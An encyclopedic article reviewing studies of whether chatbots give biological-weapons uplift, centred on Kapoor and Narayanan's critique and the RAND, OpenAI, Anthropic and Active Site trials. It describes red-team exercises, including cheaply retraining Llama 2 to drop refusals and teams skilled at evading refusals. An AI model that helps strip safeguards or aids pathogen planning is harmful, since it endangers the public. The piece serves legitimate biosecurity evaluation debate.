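# Kapoor and Narayanan's 2024 critique of studies on AI and biological weapons

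## The authors and the dispute they entered

In 2023 researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) reported that chatbots could bring people without laboratory training closer to a biological weapon, and they called for new controls on the models. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton University, thought the evidence was weak. In a few texts, most from 2024 and most co-written, they argued that such studies had to compare a chatbot with what people could already find online, that finding information was not the hard part of an attack, and that nobody had shown how much danger a freely downloadable model adds to what already exists.

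Narayanan was then a professor of computer science and director of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, where Kapoor was a researcher while finishing a doctorate. Together they wrote AI Snake Oil, a newsletter about exaggerated claims for AI, which they have since renamed AI as Normal Technology. Much of their work is about what tests of AI systems establish. In March 2023, for instance, they wrote about the scores of OpenAI's model GPT-4 on professional exams and called such scores "the wrong answer to the wrong question". Neither man is a biologist, and their writing on bioweapons is mostly about evidence.

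### Models, weights and baselines

A foundation model, such as GPT-4 or Meta's Llama 2, is a large AI model that a developer trains on broad data and that people can adapt to many uses. Its weights are the very long list of numbers that store what it has learned, and anyone with a copy of them can run the model and change it. Bommasani, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) describe a gradient of access in *Considerations for Governing Open Foundation Models*. It runs from models that nobody outside the company can use, to models that people use through a website or programming interface (GPT-4), to models whose weights anyone can download (Llama 2), to models whose developers also publish the training data and code.

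Writers discussing misuse usually reduce the gradient of openness to two classes. A model is open if its weights are widely available and closed otherwise. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) concede that this is a simplification, but they keep it because the worry about misuse begins when the developer gives up control. The developer of a closed model can monitor how people use it, refuse requests and cut off access. Once the weights are released, nobody can recall the copies, and users can run the model unobserved on their own machines and retrain it not to refuse. Bommasani and colleagues point out that the safeguards on closed models do not withstand a determined attack either, so the two classes are less distinct in practice than the definition suggests.

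Uplift is how much an AI model improves a person's performance at a harmful task. Researchers measure it against a baseline, which is whatever the person would have used otherwise, such as a search engine or an existing closed model. Marginal risk, which can be large, is the risk that a model adds beyond that baseline, so it is undefined until someone specifies the baseline.

Suppose that 10 out of 100 novices can draw up a workable plan with a search engine, and that 15 can do it with a search engine and a closed chatbot. Now a company releases an open model that is exactly as good as the chatbot. Compared with search alone, the open model enables the same five additional novices, but it adds nothing to what people can already do with the chatbot, unless the chatbot's developer would have caught and refused some of them. Much of the dispute over open models is about how many people developers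 would stop in this way.

### Two studies from MIT

The alarm began with an exercise in an MIT course called Safeguarding the Future, which Soice, Rocha and colleagues (2023) described in *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* ("Dual-use" research can serve both good and harmful ends.) Students and instructors without graduate-level training in the sciences split into three groups of three or four. Each group had an hour, one computer and a choice of chatbots, including GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Bing and Bard. The task was to get the chatbots to guide them through planning for and acquiring an agent likely to cause a pandemic. The paper's data are the groups' own reports of what they found. They reported that the chatbots named candidate pathogens and pointed to published methods, and that refusals did little to hinder them.

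Soice and colleagues concluded that language models will make pandemic-class agents widely accessible as soon as scientists credibly identify such agents, even to people with little or no laboratory training. The condition in that sentence matters. They did not think that chatbots could yet lead a novice all the way to a pandemic, and they put this down mainly to how little anyone has published about viruses that would reliably cause one. They wanted three things done:

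- outside experts should evaluate any new language model larger than GPT-3 before the public gets access to it;
- developers should leave the most dangerous publications out of the training data, which by a preliminary estimate meant under 1% of the papers in PubMed, the main index of biomedical research;
- companies that make DNA to order should screen everything they produce, and contract laboratories should screen the samples that customers send them.

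The experiment was slight, as its authors acknowledged, calling it a qualitative classroom exercise without pre-registration or detailed records. The students had already heard experts discuss deliberate pandemics, so they were not quite ordinary members of the public. A more serious gap is that no group used a search engine alone. Students could search the web on their own devices during the hour, so the chatbots' contribution cannot be separated from the web's.

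In October 2023 an overlapping team, again with the MIT biologist Kevin Esvelt as senior author, studied open models in *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access to pandemic agents?* (Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues, 2023). They ran a red-team study, in which people play attackers to see what they can do with a system. The 17 participants, recruited in and around Boston, ranged from complete non-experts to graduate students in synthetic biology. They had between one and three hours with two versions of Llama 2, then the largest model with public weights. One version kept Meta's safety training. Outside developers had retrained the other, which the team nicknamed "Spicy", to answer requests the original would refuse. The team trained Spicy further on virology papers, which made no appreciable difference.

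Gopal and colleagues told participants to be blatant about their (pretended) intentions because the team wanted to learn about future models with near-perfect safeguards, which did not exist. They reasoned that even a mediocre safeguard catches an openly malicious request, so a current model that receives only such requests can stand in for a well-protected future one. Eleven of the 17 participants followed the instruction closely. Meta's version refused nearly everything, while the Spicy version nearly always tried to help. The team then checked the chat logs against a private list of what an attacker would need to know. No participant had collected enough, though one came very close, and when the team asked the Spicy model the missing questions, it could answer them.

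They concluded that releasing the weights of more capable future models, however robust their safeguards, will spread the ability to acquire pandemic agents. They argued partly from cost, estimating that an individual would pay about $3 million to $6 million to rent the computing needed to train Llama 2, while the Spicy variant had cost about $200 to make. They proposed that developers who release weights, or fail to keep them secure, should be liable for damage above a set threshold no matter who causes it, and should have to insure themselves against it. Owners of nuclear power plants already face a stricter version of this rule. Insurers would charge more as models became more capable in biology.

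The study compares a model that refuses with one that does not, which is a fair way to measure the effect of refusals. It does not show how much the Spicy model added to a web search, which participants were also free to use. Gopal and colleagues anticipated this objection and replied in the paper that they had never claimed the models hold information that people cannot get elsewhere. They argued that a tutor who knows many fields makes the information easier to use, and that this ease affects what people attempt. This hypothesis is plausible, but testing it would have required a group without a tutor.

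### The policy argument over open models

Both papers appeared while governments were deciding what to do about open models. On 30 October 2023, President Biden signed an executive order on AI that required the Commerce Department to consult the public on models with widely available weights and report to the president. (His successor rescinded the order in 2025.) The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce agency, handled the work. In February 2024 it published more than 50 questions, with comments due by 27 March.

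Kapoor and Narayanan had taken a position before the questions came out. In December 2023 they and eight colleagues, most of them at Stanford, published the policy brief that describes the gradient of release. For each kind of misuse, Bommasani and colleagues looked for evidence that open models make things worse than closed models or older technology do. On bioweapons they judged that the evidence "remains weak". They linked to the MIT classroom exercise and objected that such studies do not acknowledge that the same information is available on Wikipedia and from the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine. An attacker would still have to produce a pathogen in a laboratory and deploy it, which takes expertise, equipment and practical experience. They suspected that controls would do more good at those later stages, such as the executive order's plan for stricter screening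 of customers who buy biological sequences. They did find that open image models had already caused documented harm through sexual imagery of children and of non-consenting adults.

*Are open foundation models actually more risky than closed ones?*, the newsletter post announcing the brief, uses stronger language. It calls the evidence for biosecurity and cybersecurity risks "overstated", a word the brief does not apply to that evidence. Calling evidence overstated suggests that somebody has made too much of it, whereas weak evidence leaves the size of a risk open. The brief says explicitly that thin evidence does not mean no risk. The post also calls for investment in early-warning indicators of risk from foundation models, including open ones. It advised policymakers to be careful, until such evidence arrived, with rules that would curb the benefits of open models without addressing their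 harms.

### The texts of 2024

Two studies published in January 2024 compared people who had a chatbot and the internet with people who had the internet alone, a comparison the MIT papers lacked. The RAND Corporation, a research institute, found no significant difference between the two groups' attack plans. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) found at most a mild uplift from GPT-4, too small to be conclusive.

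Kapoor and Narayanan's long paper on open models followed on 27 February. Kapoor and colleagues cite both new studies only in a two-sentence footnote, as finding no significant gain in access to information compared with the internet, and add that such access might not be a major barrier to an attack anyway. In an appendix, they examine a different biosecurity study in detail, by Gopal and colleagues. Biology is a small part of the paper, which weighs the benefits of open models against seven kinds of misuse and sets out a six-step framework for assessing marginal risk. Its 25 authors included many academics, as well as employees of Meta and Hugging Face, which release or host open models. They noted that the views were not necessarily those of their employers. A version appeared later in 2024 at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, as *Position: On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation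 Models*.

The other main text is an essay that Narayanan and Kapoor published in their newsletter on 12 March, *AI safety is not a model property*. Their thesis is that whether a model is safe depends largely on where and how people use it, and they argue it from phishing emails and disinformation as much as from biology. OpenAI's study gets one paragraph. They praised it for using the internet as a baseline, which they called much better than earlier work, and faulted it for stopping at information. RAND's study does not come up. The rest of what the essay has on biological weapons is a paragraph on why the laboratory stages are harder than the reading, and a remark about money: until recently, they wrote, much of the evidence on this risk had come from groups funded by a small number of organisations in effective altruism, a philanthropic movement with a strong interest in catastrophic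 risks. (Gopal and colleagues acknowledge funding from Open Philanthropy, a large foundation with close ties to that movement.)

Kapoor and Narayanan comment directly on the OpenAI and RAND studies only in a footnote and a paragraph, and in the footnote they cite the studies as support. They criticized work from 2023 for missing baselines, but they objected to OpenAI's study because a test of information gathering leaves out most of what an attacker has to do.

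Kapoor and Narayanan returned to the subject several times that year without adding much on either study. On 27 March they and 19 others signed a response to the NTIA consultation, published by Stanford's institute for human-centered AI (Stanford HAI, 2024). They urged the government to fund and carry out assessments of marginal risk, but mentioned neither OpenAI's study nor RAND's. On 9 September they and two Princeton colleagues commented on draft federal guidelines for managing misuse, in a document published by their own center (Princeton CITP, 2024). In its one sentence on biosecurity, they wrote that any assessment of language models must compare them with what people can find through search engines and Wikipedia. In October the December brief's ten authors published an article in the journal *Science* under the same title.

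In December 2024, Kapoor joined Peppin, Reuel and ten others in publishing a much fuller discussion of the studies, *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*. Some of the 13 worked for the AI developers Cohere and Mistral, and Narayanan was not involved. In the version presented at a conference in June 2025, they review the MIT classroom exercise, RAND's study and OpenAI's in turn and tabulate the sample sizes and comparison groups. They conclude that the scientific evidence available so far does not support popular concerns about AI and biological risk. They also recommend that researchers study the whole chain of steps from an idea to a released pathogen, whereas most earlier work had looked only at the information a model contains.

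## Comparing a chatbot with the internet: the RAND and OpenAI studies

Researchers can measure what a chatbot adds to internet access by randomly assigning participants to use the internet with or without a chatbot, giving everyone the same task and having experts grade the results. The difference between the two groups' average scores is an estimate of uplift. The estimate is rough when the groups are small, because people differ greatly in search skill and knowledge of biology. The RAND and OpenAI studies, published within a week of each other, both had an internet-only group, which the MIT studies lacked.

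### RAND's attack plans

On 25 January 2024, Mouton, Lucas and Guest of the RAND Corporation published *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*. Twelve teams of three researchers played attackers in four fictional scenarios, which included a doomsday cult and a private military company. In each scenario, one team had only the internet, and two others had the internet and one of two unnamed language models. The teams had seven weeks, and up to 80 hours per person, to write a plan of attack. Participants had relevant experience, and RAND suggested that each team include a strategist, someone with experience in biology and someone who knew language models.

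Four experts in biology and four in security graded the plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). They scored biological and operational feasibility separately. RAND combined the two into a viability score by taking the square root of their product, which falls below the ordinary average when one half of a plan is much weaker than the other. These were the viability scores:

| Scenario | Internet only | Internet and model A | Internet and model B |
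|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.21 | 2.87 | 1.98 |
| 2 | 4.32 | 5.11 | 3.24 |
| 3 | 3.57 | 2.37 | 3.24 |
| 4 | 2.99 | 4.22 | 3.37 |
| Average | 3.52 | 3.64 | 2.96 |

Teams with a model averaged 3.30, which is 0.22 points below the teams without one. If the models made no difference, a gap of at least that size would occur about 64% of the time (p = 0.64). No plan scored near 7, the start of the range that RAND called satisfactory.

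The scores are very noisy. The four internet-only teams ranged from 2.99 to 4.32, a spread six times as wide as the gap RAND was trying to interpret. The published figures imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly −1.2 to +0.8 points, so the models could have made plans noticeably worse or better. Mouton and colleagues acknowledged the problem, estimating that they could have detected a change of about 1.0 point but would have needed a sample ten times as large to detect one of 0.22.

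Refusals also limited how much the chatbots helped. Model A refused many detailed questions, and most of its users went back to searching the web. Model B answered more readily, but its users had to coax answers from it and then check them. RAND did not test a model without safeguards, so its result applies to the safeguarded chatbots of summer 2023.

Three extra teams, all with a model, worked on the third scenario. Two had operational experience but little knowledge of biology or language models, and they scored 2.12 and 1.25. The third team was skilled at getting around refusals and scored 5.24, the highest of all 15 teams. However, only four experts graded its plan, and they skipped the discussion that had lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average. Mouton and colleagues attributed the team's success in biology to diligent reading of the academic literature,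 not to the chatbot, and concluded that who was on a team seemed to matter more than whether it had a model.

Mouton and colleagues concluded that planning a biological attack was beyond what the models of the time could assist with, but also that their results "do not and could not disprove the existence of risk". With 12 teams, the second, weaker conclusion is much easier to defend. The better evidence for the first is probably the chat logs, in which they found nothing that gave the teams with a model a meaningful advantage.

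### OpenAI's five tasks

OpenAI's study, published on 31 January, had more people and narrower tasks. Fifty biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience took part, along with 50 students who had taken at least one university course in biology. OpenAI randomly assigned half of each group to use only the internet and the other half to use GPT-4 as well. Everyone worked alone for up to five hours. The five research tasks covered one stage each, from choosing an agent to releasing it. Each task concerned a different agent and process, so that nobody would learn a complete recipe. Specialists at Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy, wrote the tasks and graded the answers without knowing who had used the model.

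With GPT-4, the experts scored 0.88 points higher out of 10 for accuracy (including the key steps) and 0.82 higher for completeness (including the necessary details). The students scored 0.25 higher for accuracy and 0.41 higher for completeness. Neither group became faster or more original. OpenAI suspected that part of the gain in completeness came from the length of the model's answers, since people searching the web do not write down everything they find.

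The experts' larger gain in these figures could come from their expertise or from the missing safeguards in their version of GPT-4, and the study's design cannot separate the two. The students used the public version and spent a fair amount of time working around its refusals, whereas the experts had a research version that answered dangerous questions directly.

### The dispute over significance

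OpenAI reported that none of these differences was statistically significant. A result is significant if chance alone would produce one that large less often than a chosen cutoff, usually 5% of the time. Running many tests will therefore produce some false positives. OpenAI compared the groups on every measure, for each task and each cohort. If that means five measures, five tasks and two cohorts, it ran 50 tests, and two or three would pass a 5% cutoff even if GPT-4 gave no help. To guard against such false positives, OpenAI applied the Bonferroni correction, which divides the cutoff by the number of tests. With 50 tests, the cutoff would be 0.1%, though OpenAI did not state the figure it used.

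OpenAI added in a footnote that if it had assessed only total accuracy, and so had not needed the correction, "this difference would be statistically significant". It gave no p-value there and did not say whether it meant the experts, the students or both.

Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, thought the footnote overturned the study's main finding. He argued in his newsletter that the correction is meant for fishing expeditions, in which someone tries many unrelated comparisons and reports the one that worked. In his view, OpenAI needed only one test because it had an obvious question from the start, whether a language model makes people more accurate. He guessed that OpenAI had misanalyzed its data by accident. He also pointed out that the experts with GPT-4 did better on all five tasks, which he compared to five coins all landing tails, a 1 in 32 chance.

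Marcus is right that total accuracy is the natural measure to test, and that a correction across 50 overlapping comparisons is harsh. His coin comparison is weaker because the same 25 people did all five tasks. If the GPT-4 group happened to contain slightly better biologists, it would tend to come out ahead on every task. OpenAI also does not report choosing total accuracy as its main measure before seeing the data, so a single uncorrected test is not fully convincing. Marcus called for a larger study of experts with one test registered in advance.

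The size of the groups limits what either analysis could have found. For two groups of 25, the smallest effect that a test is likely to detect, in standard deviations (a measure of how widely individual scores are spread), is approximately

(z for the cutoff + z for the power) × √(2/25)

where the power is the chance of detecting an effect that is really there, and z converts each probability into standard deviations. With a 5% cutoff, a test that looks only for improvement and 80% power, this comes to (1.64 + 0.84) × 0.28, or about 0.7. With a cutoff of 0.1%, the 1.64 becomes 3.09 and the answer rises to about 1.1. Now suppose that GPT-4 really improved scores by half a standard deviation, which researchers usually call a medium effect. The uncorrected test would catch it a little over half the time, and the corrected one less than one time in ten.

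Small samples also weaken one of Marcus's own examples. On one task, 4 of the 25 experts with GPT-4 reached OpenAI's level of concern, 8 points out of 10, compared with 1 of the 25 without it. Marcus wrote that on one interpretation experts were four times more likely to succeed with the model. But if five of the 50 experts were going to reach that level anyway, the probability that at least four of them would land in the GPT-4 group by luck is about 0.17. This figure comes from Fisher's exact test, which counts the ways of dividing the five between the groups. Marcus had also picked this task from among five.

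OpenAI defended the correction only weakly. In the same post, it noted that standard statistical methods aim to prevent false positives, whereas a false negative may be much worse in a test for danger. It had wanted a "tripwire" that would warn of trouble, but with these group sizes and this cutoff, the test would have missed most moderate effects. OpenAI's interpretation, which seems about right, was that the research version of GPT-4 may increase experts' ability to find information about biological threats, but that it did not know how much the increase would matter in practice.

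### From "not significant" to "no increase"

Kapoor and colleagues wrote in their footnote on the two studies that access to language models "does not significantly increase" access to the information needed for an attack, compared with the internet. This is a nearly accurate report of the test results, though RAND graded whole plans and so measured access to information only indirectly. But a reader who takes "significantly" in its everyday sense will think the studies found the increase to be small, and neither study was big enough to show that.

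The footnote also groups together two studies that OpenAI thought reached different conclusions. OpenAI read RAND's study as concluding that language models did not increase access to information, and suggested that its own conclusion differed partly because it used a version of GPT-4 without refusals and a larger sample.

To support a conclusion of "no increase", researchers first have to decide how large an increase would matter, then run a study large enough to rule it out. OpenAI said explicitly that it did not know what size of increase would matter. Kapoor and colleagues wrote that studies with gaps were not necessarily flawed, but were insufficient on their own to demonstrate added risk. By the same standard, the RAND and OpenAI studies were insufficient to demonstrate that there was no added risk. They did support the more modest claim that, as of early 2024, nobody had shown that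 chatbots add much to a web search.

Press coverage was mostly reassuring. Bloomberg, in a passage that Marcus quotes, reported that GPT-4 posed "at most" a slight risk. Matthew Walsh (2024) was more cautious, writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that both teams might have overstated their results. RAND had announced that language models do not increase the risk of an attack by a non-state actor, although it had examined only the writing of plans. Walsh also noted that the same score differences might have been statistically significant with many more participants. He wrongly criticized OpenAI for using a single threat scenario, since its five tasks concerned different agents.

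Some people who worry a great deal about AI also accepted the reassuring reading. *Reassessing AI and Biorisk*, a spring 2024 issue of the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, said the two studies suggest that chatbots do not substantially increase the marginal risk. It added that some of the models tested had been trained to refuse harmful requests, and that future models could be more dangerous.

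*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, a paper from July 2026, still cites both studies as finding no significant effect, though it notes the small samples and the age of RAND's models. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a review from September 2026, reports that the controlled studies found limited evidence that general-purpose models add much beyond internet access. By then, newer trials had produced different results.

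### Trials since 2024

Anthropic had run a similar comparison for its model Claude 3 in early 2024. According to the Center for AI Safety, people who had the model without safeguards were slightly more accurate, but not by enough to trigger an internal review. The results for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 were much stronger. Participants had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, using either basic internet resources alone or those resources plus Claude without safeguards. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) reports that each group had 8 to 10 people and that the consultancy Deloitte did the grading. In its system card, the safety report that accompanies a model, Anthropic reported that the group with Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as the control group.

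Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) presented this trial as an important update to RAND's experiment. Models had improved since then, but Anthropic had also removed the refusals that slowed RAND's teams, so better models may not explain the whole change.

The multiple is an awkward measure because the control group earned about a quarter of the available points. A score 2.53 times as high is somewhat over 60%, and no model could have scored more than four times as much. *Claude 4 You Safety and Alignment*, a commentary on the release, contains the same objection, that a fivefold uplift on 25% would be 125%. A score of 60% also does not mean that a plan has a 60% chance of working. With nine people in a group, the formula above gives a detectable effect of about 1.2 standard deviations, so a trial this small can reveal only a very large difference.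 In TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, described the performance as "significantly greater" than with Google or earlier models. Anthropic introduced stricter safeguards as a precaution, because it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with a basic scientific education to make such weapons.

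In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute listed no human uplift trial for six other developers, including OpenAI, whose GPT-4 study was by then 18 months old.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, February 2026) provided the most detailed evidence from outside the developers. It compared 57 novices with and without language models on eight sets of computer-based biology problems. Most of the researchers worked at the data company Scale AI or the biosecurity organization SecureBio. Ten participants with no scientific background alternated between the two conditions. The other 47, who had scientific training and could program, mostly did one long task each under a single condition. Participants with models could use several, including OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, and had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

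The main result is that novices with models had 4.16 times the odds of answering correctly as novices without them (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Accuracy was about 5% without models and just over 17% with them, roughly three and a half times as high. Unlike the gains in the 2024 studies, this one is far too large to attribute to chance. On a test of practical virology problems, novices averaged 28% with models and 5% without, while expert virologists working without models averaged 22%. Most participants with models showed no sign of difficulty getting past the safeguards. The models alone often did better than the novices using them.

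The models did not help on one of the eight sets, a long virology design task, where novices scored 0.53 with them and 0.58 without. Zhang and colleagues suspect the reason is that they had given everyone the key scientific paper, so nobody had to search for it. They had also accidentally left out part of the instructions, and some models refused to help, so the result is hard to interpret. If their explanation is right, though, chatbots help novices partly by leading them to the right source, which the control group had failed to find with a search engine.

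Zhang and colleagues had to tell the control group to avoid the AI summaries that Google now puts above its search results. OpenAI had imposed a similar ban in 2024. The baseline is therefore the internet without language models, which most people no longer use. A trial against that baseline measures the total contribution of language models, but gives little information about what one more model adds.

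Anthropic's later trials have given mixed results. *Section 2*, an outside summary of the risk evaluations in the company's 2026 system card for Mythos Preview, describes a virology planning trial in which participants using that model made an average of 4.3 critical errors. The averages for two earlier models were 5.6 with Opus 4.5 and 6.6 with the newer Opus 4.6. Nobody produced a complete protocol. In a separate trial of catastrophic scenarios, the graders found no plan that was both greatly improved by the model and likely to succeed. Anthropic judged that a later model, Mythos 5.1, could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It also judged, with some uncertainty, that the model could not yet replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one.

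In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), Anterola, Ball and colleagues tried to use evidence of this kind to set a common danger threshold for all developers. They gave an illustrative calculation for cyberattacks but found the evidence on biology too thin to support a number.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes one of the newest trials, from November 2026, which had no internet-only group. A small group of novices had five hours to plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus, each using only Beam or only a rival model, Kimi K3. Results did not differ significantly between the two models, and one participant's result was far from the others. Beam's developers concluded that neither model offers novices material uplift. A comparison of two chatbots cannot establish that neither is better than a web search, although the plans may well have been poor.

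## Finding information and doing laboratory work

Participants in the planning trials wrote documents but did no laboratory work. Narayanan and Kapoor thought such tests left out the hard part of an attack. In *AI safety is not a model property*, they made this objection part of a wider argument about where defences against misuse belong.

### What a model cannot know

The argument starts with phishing emails, which may be identical to ordinary work emails. The harmful part is the linked web page or the attachment, which is not given to the model writing the email. A developer could therefore prevent its model from writing phishing emails only by preventing it from writing any emails.

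Narayanan and Kapoor write that the information an attacker needs is already online. They say the hard parts are getting the materials, growing cells without killing them or catching an infection, and spreading the finished weapon. They accept that AI could help here, since it is of some use in almost all knowledge work. But most of an attacker's questions would be about ordinary synthetic biology and would not reveal their purpose. A model could be guaranteed never to help a bioterrorist only if it refused all bioengineering requests. They conclude that the main defences must be outside the model, at the points where an attacker tries to use its output, just as email scanners defend against phishing.

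This works better for the ordinary questions than for the rest. Narayanan and Kapoor make an exception for material that is harmful however it is used, such as sexual imagery of children, and they want models to refuse to produce it. Instructions for making a specific dangerous virus arguably belong in this category, though Narayanan and Kapoor do not include them. Refusing to give those instructions would not stop a trained biologist, who can manage with answers to ordinary questions, but it might stop a novice. Most of the alarm in 2023 was about novices.

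In Transformer's February 2026 article *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, the risk researcher David Manheim and the biosecurity specialist Steph Batalis of Georgetown University agree that the vast majority of useful measures have nothing to do with AI. Screening orders for synthetic DNA is an obvious first step, but US law did not require it when the article appeared. Manheim also favoured one defence within the AI model itself, which was to leave the microbiology of infectious disease out of its training data. Soice and colleagues had proposed a narrower version of this in 2023.

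### Who would run the harder test

Narayanan and Kapoor preferred OpenAI's study to earlier ones that had no internet baseline, but they objected that a few hours of searching is a small part of making a weapon. An attacker needs a laboratory, reagents and equipment before starting, and they thought the real question was whether AI helps people get these. OpenAI's study did not address this. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* quotes OpenAI's statement that "information access alone is insufficient to create a biological threat" and its acknowledgement that it had not tested whether anyone could physically build one.

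Kapoor and Narayanan did not expect developers to go further voluntarily. When testers find that a model produces dangerous text, the developer can train it to stop and so avoid bad press. But if testers find that the model is useful throughout an attack, in ways that look like ordinary work, the developer cannot train this away and must admit to releasing the model anyway, so it is better off not finding out.

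Narayanan and Kapoor therefore wanted outsiders to lead the testing, though they were wary of outsiders' funding too. They noted that effective altruism money had paid for much of the early evidence. They also pointed to a letter in which members of the House science committee complained that two federal bodies, the National Institute of Standards and Technology and the AI Safety Institute, lacked transparency about how they planned to fund outside evaluators.

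Developers have since disclosed more than this argument suggests. Anthropic published the 2025 planning trial in which its model more than doubled participants' scores, and it tightened its safeguards at the same time. This is still roughly consistent with the incentive Kapoor and Narayanan described, because Anthropic could announce a remedy along with the problem.

### From a plan to a pathogen

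Kapoor and 12 co-authors developed the point about later stages in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*. They describe a chain that runs from a malicious intention to an idea, biological data (such as a genome), a live organism, testing and release. A chatbot's information helps mostly near the beginning. They cite estimates that only about 30,000 people worldwide have the skills and access to materials that the later steps require.

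Kapoor and Narayanan conclude that the chatbots then available did not meaningfully increase the risk of someone planning and carrying out an attack, compared with internet access. This goes further than their evidence. By their own account, no empirical study had examined how better information affects the later steps of an attack, so the size of the effect was unknown. They also say every comparison with the internet showed a non-significant increase, but they list the significance of Anthropic's Claude 3 result as unclear.

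If an attacker has a 50% chance of producing a sound plan and, with one, a 1% chance of succeeding in the laboratory, the overall chance of success is 0.50 × 0.01, or 0.5%. If a chatbot raises the chance of a sound plan to 75% but doesn't help with the laboratory work, the overall chance becomes 0.75%. The absolute risk is still low, but it has grown by half. The difficulty of the laboratory work doesn't reduce this proportional increase.

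The bottleneck limits how much better planning can raise the overall risk, since even perfect planning could only double the original figure, to 1%. But the possible increase is this small only because planning was already fairly easy. If people with a search engine produced a sound plan 5% of the time, perfect planning would multiply the overall risk by 20. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument therefore depends on both the premise that laboratory work is hard and the premise that the information is already easy to find and use. The second premise looks weaker, since Zhang and colleagues found that language models more than tripled novices' accuracy on biology problems.

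If the chatbot also doubles the chance of success in the laboratory, to 2%, the overall chance rises to 1.5%, three times the original figure. The size of the increase therefore depends heavily on whether a chatbot can help with the practical work.

### Whether advice can replace practice

In an online discussion with a different critic of the biosecurity studies, one of Gopal's co-authors argued that a chatbot can help with laboratory work. The co-author recalled starting out in a synthetic biology laboratory and mostly asking how to check whether a procedure had worked, not how to hold a pipette. A senior student used to answer such questions, and a chatbot probably could now. Another participant objected that these questions are innocent and that closed chatbots answer them too, so a developer could prevent this help only by blocking all biology questions. Narayanan and Kapoor objected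 to relying on refusals for much the same reason. The objection is a good one, but anyone who makes it accepts that the chatbot helps.

Novices lack tacit knowledge, meaning know-how that people find hard to write down or teach. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, published by RAND, argue that safety assessments rely too much on this concept. They examine the case of a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build a bomb, and they try to identify the elements of technical success that a model can put into words. They then question three models from 2024 about producing a live virus from synthetic DNA and judge the guidance accurate. They conclude that such models can already guide motivated users towards a biological weapon. But questioning a model doesn't test whether a novice could follow its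 instructions, and success with explosives is an imperfect guide to work with living cells.

Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, estimate that someone can learn manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, but needs years to learn to diagnose unfamiliar failures. They argue that the simplest route to misuse needs only the basic skills, which thousands of students learn every year. Separating these skills is more useful than treating tacit knowledge as a single barrier, though most of those students have teachers.

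Some of the later steps are also closer to desk work than laboratory work. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo made a nerve agent and used it to kill 14 people on the Tokyo subway in 1995. Manheim told Transformer that the cult had not worked out where or how to release it. By the article's estimate, the cult's original plan for the release could have killed hundreds of people or more. Jasper Götting of SecureBio said in the same article that this operational side of weapons development is less well understood. Release is hard, as Narayanan and Kapoor say, but a planning assistant might help with parts of it.

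### A trial with 153 novices

The best evidence on laboratory work comes from a randomized trial that the nonprofit Active Site ran in Massachusetts in the summer of 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports that 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, worked without human guidance for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. A control group of 76 had internet access with language models blocked. The other 77 had internet access and the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, without the usual safety filters. Earlier hands-on studies had been small or short, and the pilots had at most ten participants.

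Participants had an equipped laboratory and a set of goals, but no instructions for reaching them. Three core tasks stood in for the main steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence, and the virus they had to produce cannot replicate on its own. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had made them. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives the success rates for the individual tasks:

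| Task | Internet only | Internet and models |
|---|---|---|
| Pipetting (warm-up) | 78% | 82% |
| Growing human cells (core) | 55% | 69% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 18% | 16% |
| Producing a virus (core) | 12% | 18% |
| Measuring RNA (extension) | 7% | 10% |

Four people with access to AI models (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with five without (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models could have cut the success rate to about a quarter or raised it more than two and a half times. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them, and specialists and skilled forecasters had predicted 12% and 27% in a survey. Because so few people succeeded, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

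Most of the other differences favour the group with models. The largest was in growing cells, with a p-value of 0.059 for the whole sample and 0.025 among the 128 people who attended nearly every session. A Bonferroni correction for the four tasks after the warm-up would lower the cutoff to 0.0125, and both p-values are above that. The group with models also finished the cell task about six days sooner. For 21 of the 22 steps that the team tracked, more people completed the step with models than without. The results for these steps are closely related, because people who never start a procedure cannot complete its later stages.

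In an analysis designed after the results were in, Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that models multiply success at a typical task by 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. A modest benefit seems the most likely interpretation, and a very large one is hard to reconcile with the data.

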